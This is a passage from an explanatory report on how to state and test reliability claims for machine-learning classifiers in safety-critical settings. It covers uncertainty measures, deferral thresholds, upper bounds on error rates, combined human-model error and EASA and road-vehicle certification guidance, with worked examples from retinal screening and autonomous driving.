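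Whether a system meets an error limit can depend on whether its errors are divided by all inputs or only by the inputs it answers. If the limit is 2%, measure B meets it by the first calculation, the remaining error rate, but not by the second. On CIFAR-10, Henne and colleagues could lower the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by accepting a remaining accuracy rate of 75%, which means the model answered 75% of all images correctly. It therefore answered 77% of the images, and about 2.6% of those answers were wrong.

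Some limits on the remaining error may be unreachable with a given score. On photographs of German traffic signs, Henne and colleagues found that thresholds on the ordinary top probability could not lower the remaining error as far as thresholds on the other scores could. Their study compares methods rather than formulas applied to one set of predictions. It also ran one method on a larger network than the rest, so its ranking of the methods may partly reflect network size.

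### Ranking cases by the risk of harm

When two measures rank the same cases differently, at most one ranking can match the true risk. Aravantinos and Schlicht imagine two classifiers that both recognise a pedestrian in lidar data but report different uncertainties, and ask which uncertainty to trust. Checking these estimates directly is very hard because nobody knows the true value. Drawing more predictions does not answer the question either, because the predictions come from the networks and not from repeated experiments in the world.

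They consider it most promising to count how many faults an uncertainty estimate detects once the developer has set a threshold, rather than interpret the number itself. The developer can then use a test to compare measures that disagree. The test needs a list of faults specific enough to reflect the harm. For example, the list would contain "pedestrian mistaken for a car" rather than "wrong class", and would give a direction error in degrees rather than just say "wrong direction". The developer then calculates the share of each type of fault that was detected.

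A list like this can change which of the two measures looks better. Suppose that in 50 of the 500 errors, the model classifies an eye that needs a referral as healthy. Measure A detects 25 of these errors and measure B detects 45. Measure A still leaves fewer errors overall, but 25 of its 8,000 answers wrongly send a patient home, compared with 5 for measure B. A manufacturer could truthfully claim "fewer than 2% wrong answers" only with measure A, and "fewer than one missed referral per 1,000 answers" only with measure B.

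The remedy is to derive the measure from how harmful each error is, since ranking cases by expected loss is provably the best order for that loss. Once a clinic has stated how harmful it considers each error, the developer knows which measure to test first. But people can reasonably disagree about how many needless appointments are as bad as one missed case, and the resulting measure can still fail if the model's probabilities are wrong. The developer therefore still needs to count the faults the measure detects.

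### From the test set to the clinic

The experiments with CIFAR-10 showed that two measures that agree on the test set may disagree on unfamiliar images. Measure A's advantage of 100 errors has therefore been shown only for the hospitals in the test. Measure B could be better at other hospitals, and testing on more photographs from the same hospitals would not reveal this.

Developers can test a system on the changes in conditions that they expect. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) develops such tests around a system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. One test withholds random combinations of conditions from training and then evaluates the model on them. The developer of a retinal imaging model could, for example, withhold every photograph that one camera took of older patients. Another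 test checks calibration within subgroups as well as on average. These tests cover only the changes that someone thought of.

The other reply is to limit the claim to stated conditions and monitor whether they hold. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain. It expects the developer to detect inputs outside the domain and to provide functions that keep the operation safe when they occur. According to EASA, monitoring can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector. But such a detector is itself an uncertainty measure with a threshold, and another detector may flag different images, so the original problem returns.

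### Setting the threshold

A developer who tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best result will overstate the system's performance. Choosing among several measures makes this worse, because ten measures with 100 possible thresholds each give 1,000 chances to find a favourable result. The standard solution is to divide the labelled data into three parts, using one to choose the measure, another to set the threshold and the last to run the final test. This is expensive in medicine, where specialists have to label every image.

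Even a properly set threshold only roughly determines the doctors' workload. If the developer sets it so that 20% of 1,000 photographs go to a doctor, the share in use will usually be between about 17.5% and 22.5%, even without distribution shift. For a clinic that takes 10,000 photographs a year, that is 1,750 to 2,250 reviews. Distribution shift can change the share far more, as it did in the tests of safety filters.

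The reliability claim no longer holds if the doctors cannot review every flagged photograph. If a threshold flags 2,500 photographs and the doctors have time for only 2,000, someone will raise the threshold or leave some of the photographs unread. The model then decides cases that the test had counted as handed over to doctors. A claim should therefore state what happens when more photographs are flagged than the doctors can review.

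### What happens to the cases handed over

A claim about the model's answers leaves out the patients whose photographs go to a doctor. The choice of measure affects these patients too, because it determines which cases doctors see. Suppose measure A mostly selects borderline eyes, and doctors misjudge 8% of them. Measure B selects more photographs from unfamiliar cameras, which doctors find easier, and they misjudge 2%. With measure A, the model makes 100 undetected errors and the doctors make 160, for a total of 260. With measure B, the model makes 200 and the doctors 40, for a total of 240. Measure B would then leave fewer patients with a wrong result, even though it fails the 2% claim about the model's answers.

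To find this out, a clinic has to test the doctors and the model together on the photographs that the chosen measure selects. Doctors' accuracy on an ordinary mix of photographs is a poor substitute. EASA (2026) makes a related point, warning aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

In a vehicle, a backup system has to take over, and engineers can sometimes prove that it works. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, pair a machine-learning driving system with a simpler safety layer. The safety layer uses a conventional algorithm on lidar data, which is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

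$$y \ge kx+b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for the guarantee to apply, and this sets a maximum speed at which the car can provably avoid a collision.

An earlier version of the design stopped the car whenever the safety layer detected a dangerous obstacle that the learned system had missed. In the new version, the safety layer first reports the violated limit to the learned system and asks for another action. It takes over only if the second proposal is also unsafe. The proof that the chosen action always respects the safety limits needs three assumptions:

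- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which a safe action is available, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The safety layer operates within its stated limits.

Bansal and colleagues contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee. Their check runs regardless of the model's confidence, so within its limits safety does not depend on which measure the developer chose. It also ignores the obstacle's class, so changes of label like those before the Tempe crash would not affect it. But the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the last assumption, again, may not hold in the conditions of use. A retinal clinic has no such backup, because no simple algorithm can verify a grade.

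### Choosing before seeing the results

A developer who compares many measures on the final test and reports the best one may have picked one that did well by chance. Suppose the system's true error rate on the cases it answers is 2.5% whichever of ten measures it uses, and that it answers 800 test cases with each. Each measure then has roughly a 15% chance of an observed error rate below 2%. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten fell below 2% would be about 80%. Results for measures computed from the same predictions tend to be correlated, so the real chance is lower, but it is still higher than for one measure.

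Declaring the measure, the metric and the threshold in advance prevents a developer from choosing them after seeing the results. The declaration has to be on record with someone other than the developer so that it can be checked. It also has to name the method and its settings, because a different dropout rate can change every score. But declaring a measure in advance does not make it a good one. A manufacturer that committed to one measure would have to report that its system had failed, even if the system would have met the limit under another.

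The manufacturer can either switch to measure A and collect a new test set, or declare a shortlist of measures at the start and meet a stricter standard of proof. With ten measures on the list, it would allow each one a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%. This keeps the chance that any of them passes wrongly at no more than 5%, even if the scores are correlated. When no failures occur, the stricter standard requires less than twice as many test cases.

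### How many cases a claim needs

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a claim that the error rate is "below 2%", a developer therefore needs about 150 answered cases with no errors. A claim of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 cases, and one in a million needs three million. If ten measures are on the shortlist, the 3 in the formula becomes 5.3 for each of them.

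A test with some failures needs more cases to support the same claim than a test with none. In the worked example, measure A left 100 errors among 8,000 answers. The 95% upper bound is about 1.5%, which supports the claim of "below 2%". With 10 errors among 800 answers, the observed rate would still be 1.25%, but the upper bound would be 2.1%, and the claim would fail under both measures. The developer could allow at most nine errors in 800 answers. This limit also guards against choosing a measure that did well by luck, because a measure that truly leaves 2.5% of answers wrong has only about a 0.5% chance of meeting it.

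The upper bound on the rate of a dangerous error depends on how many patients could have suffered it. If 200 of the 8,000 answered photographs show severe disease and the model misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate for severe disease is 3/200, or 1.5%. The other 7,800 photographs do not lower this bound. An uncertainty measure that defers most of the severe cases raises the bound, because it leaves fewer of them among the answered photographs. Two measures can therefore leave the same number of missed severe cases but support reliability claims of different strength.

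Independence is a strong condition. Two photographs of the same patient's eyes, or successive video frames of the same pedestrian, are likely to produce the same mistake, so they count for less than two independent cases. The same applies to photographs from the same hospital. Suppose the 8,000 photographs come from ten hospitals, chosen at random from all those that might buy the system, and the error rate is below the limit in each. For a claim about the next hospital, $n$ is ten, not 8,000, and the upper bound on the share of hospitals where the system would exceed the limit is 26%.

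### Combining alarms from two measures

If each measure detects errors that the other misses, a developer might hand over every case that either one flags. Here is one way the alarms in the worked example could overlap:

| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both measures | 1,200 | 280 | 23% |
| Flagged by A only | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Flagged by B only | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
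| Flagged by neither | 7,200 | 80 | 1.1% |

The combined rule sends 2,800 photographs to doctors and leaves 80 errors among 7,200 answers, a rate of 1.1% compared with 1.25% for measure A alone. The doctors find 20 more errors in the 800 extra reviews, or one per 40 reviews, compared with one per five reviews with measure A alone.

A fair comparison gives both rules the same number of reviews. Lowering measure A's threshold would also send 800 more photographs to doctors, and this would catch as many errors as the combination if the model were wrong on 20 of them. That is an error rate of 2.5%, only twice the average among all the photographs that measure A had left to the model. Since the extra photographs would be the most uncertain of those, measure A alone could well catch as many errors. If the doctors can only review 2,000 photographs, the developer has to set both thresholds to flag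 fewer photographs, and the combination may do worse than measure A. Combining the measures is most likely to help when they are used for different purposes, such as finding dangerous mistakes and finding unfamiliar patients.

A developer also cannot multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many errors both measures miss. Measure A misses 20% of the errors and measure B misses 40%. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same 8% of the errors, or 40. In the table, both miss 80, because measures computed from the same predictions tend to miss the same confident mistakes. EASA warns about this in ordinary redundant systems and recommends checking that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors, a check that two formulas applied to one ensemble would probably fail.

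### Disagreement as a warning

A developer could also hand a case to a doctor whenever the measures disagree, but this works badly as the only rule. In the table, the measures disagree about 1,600 photographs, which contain 140 of the errors. If doctors reviewed only those, 4.3% of the answers would be wrong, because the model would still handle the photographs that both measures flag. The rule also treats all disagreements alike, although a photograph that only measure A flags is six times as likely to be an error as one that only measure B flags.

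Disagreement may be more useful for monitoring the system as a whole. In the test, the measures disagreed on 16% of the photographs. A rise to 20% over the next 1,000 patients would probably not be due to chance, which would normally move the figure by no more than about 2.3 percentage points. The clinic could detect the rise without knowing any correct grades. The CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that the share would often change under distribution shift, but a developer would have to confirm this on data with the relevant kind of shift.

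The alarm would not show what had changed. In the genomics experiments, uncertainty methods disagreed strongly about cell types on ordinary test data that all the models classified almost perfectly. A stable share of disagreement would not prove that the system is safe either, because the measures also agree when every network makes the same confident mistake.

### Reporting several metrics

Publishing several metrics makes it harder to hide a weakness, but someone still has to choose which metric determines whether a system passes. The recalibration experiments showed that the same correction can improve one metric and worsen another. If a manufacturer needs a passing score on only one of the metrics, each additional metric makes the test easier. If it needs a passing score on all of them, a good system could fail because of a metric that has little connection to patient harm.

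It makes sense to choose the deciding metric based on the claim. For the claim of "below 2%", that metric is the upper bound on the error rate among cases the model answers at the declared threshold. The share of cases handed over should be reported with it, because a model can achieve a low error rate by answering very few cases. The detection rate for each dangerous fault and the combined error rate of the doctors and the model cover harms that the claim leaves out. Calibration error and areas under curves can still help engineers find the cause of a problem.

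### What regulators and standards ask for

European aviation guidance does not prescribe how to calculate a system's uncertainty. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA sets the objective that a system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. An applicant could meet this objective with entropy, the top probability or mutual information, although these may lead to different conclusions about the same system.

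Under its safety-assessment objective, EASA expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how likely each failure is, for systems that need a quantitative assessment. It also expects margins for the gap between performance on the development data and performance on new data, and notes that the errors used in such calculations are averages. The applicant chooses the metrics, but they must be informative about actual reliability. The applicant should also define the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for in-service monitoring in advance.

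EASA also asks applicants to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatoric or epistemic. This is safer than asking for a separate score for each type, because an engineer can recognise sensor noise or a gap in the training data without a formula. Checking the classification with a score could mislead the engineer. For example, EASA counts wrong labels as an aleatoric source, but in the genomics experiments, swapping training labels also raised mutual information, the usual epistemic score.

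For now, no such argument is enough for the most critical functions. EASA states that it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts stay below the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems. It also acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult, and cites *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, railway and car engineers. The white paper lists "probabilistic assessment" first among seven main challenges.

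These documents are still guidance and proposals, not binding rules. Issue 02 describes itself as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses it as the basis. EASA published the first formal proposal on 10 November 2025 and intends it to provide detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the list of recent work that EASA gave aviation authorities in September 2026 does not include one.

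The same list includes a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to systems that operate with a remote human or none at all. The premise about the fallback is harder to defend for these systems, because there may be nobody present to take over a case.

Road-vehicle standards had similar gaps in 2021. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and the standards of the time, and found that ISO 26262 did not address the special features of machine learning. ISO/PAS 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without any fault in the program, came closer to doing so but offered no strict criteria for uncertainty. The review predates ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, so it does not describe the current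 rules.
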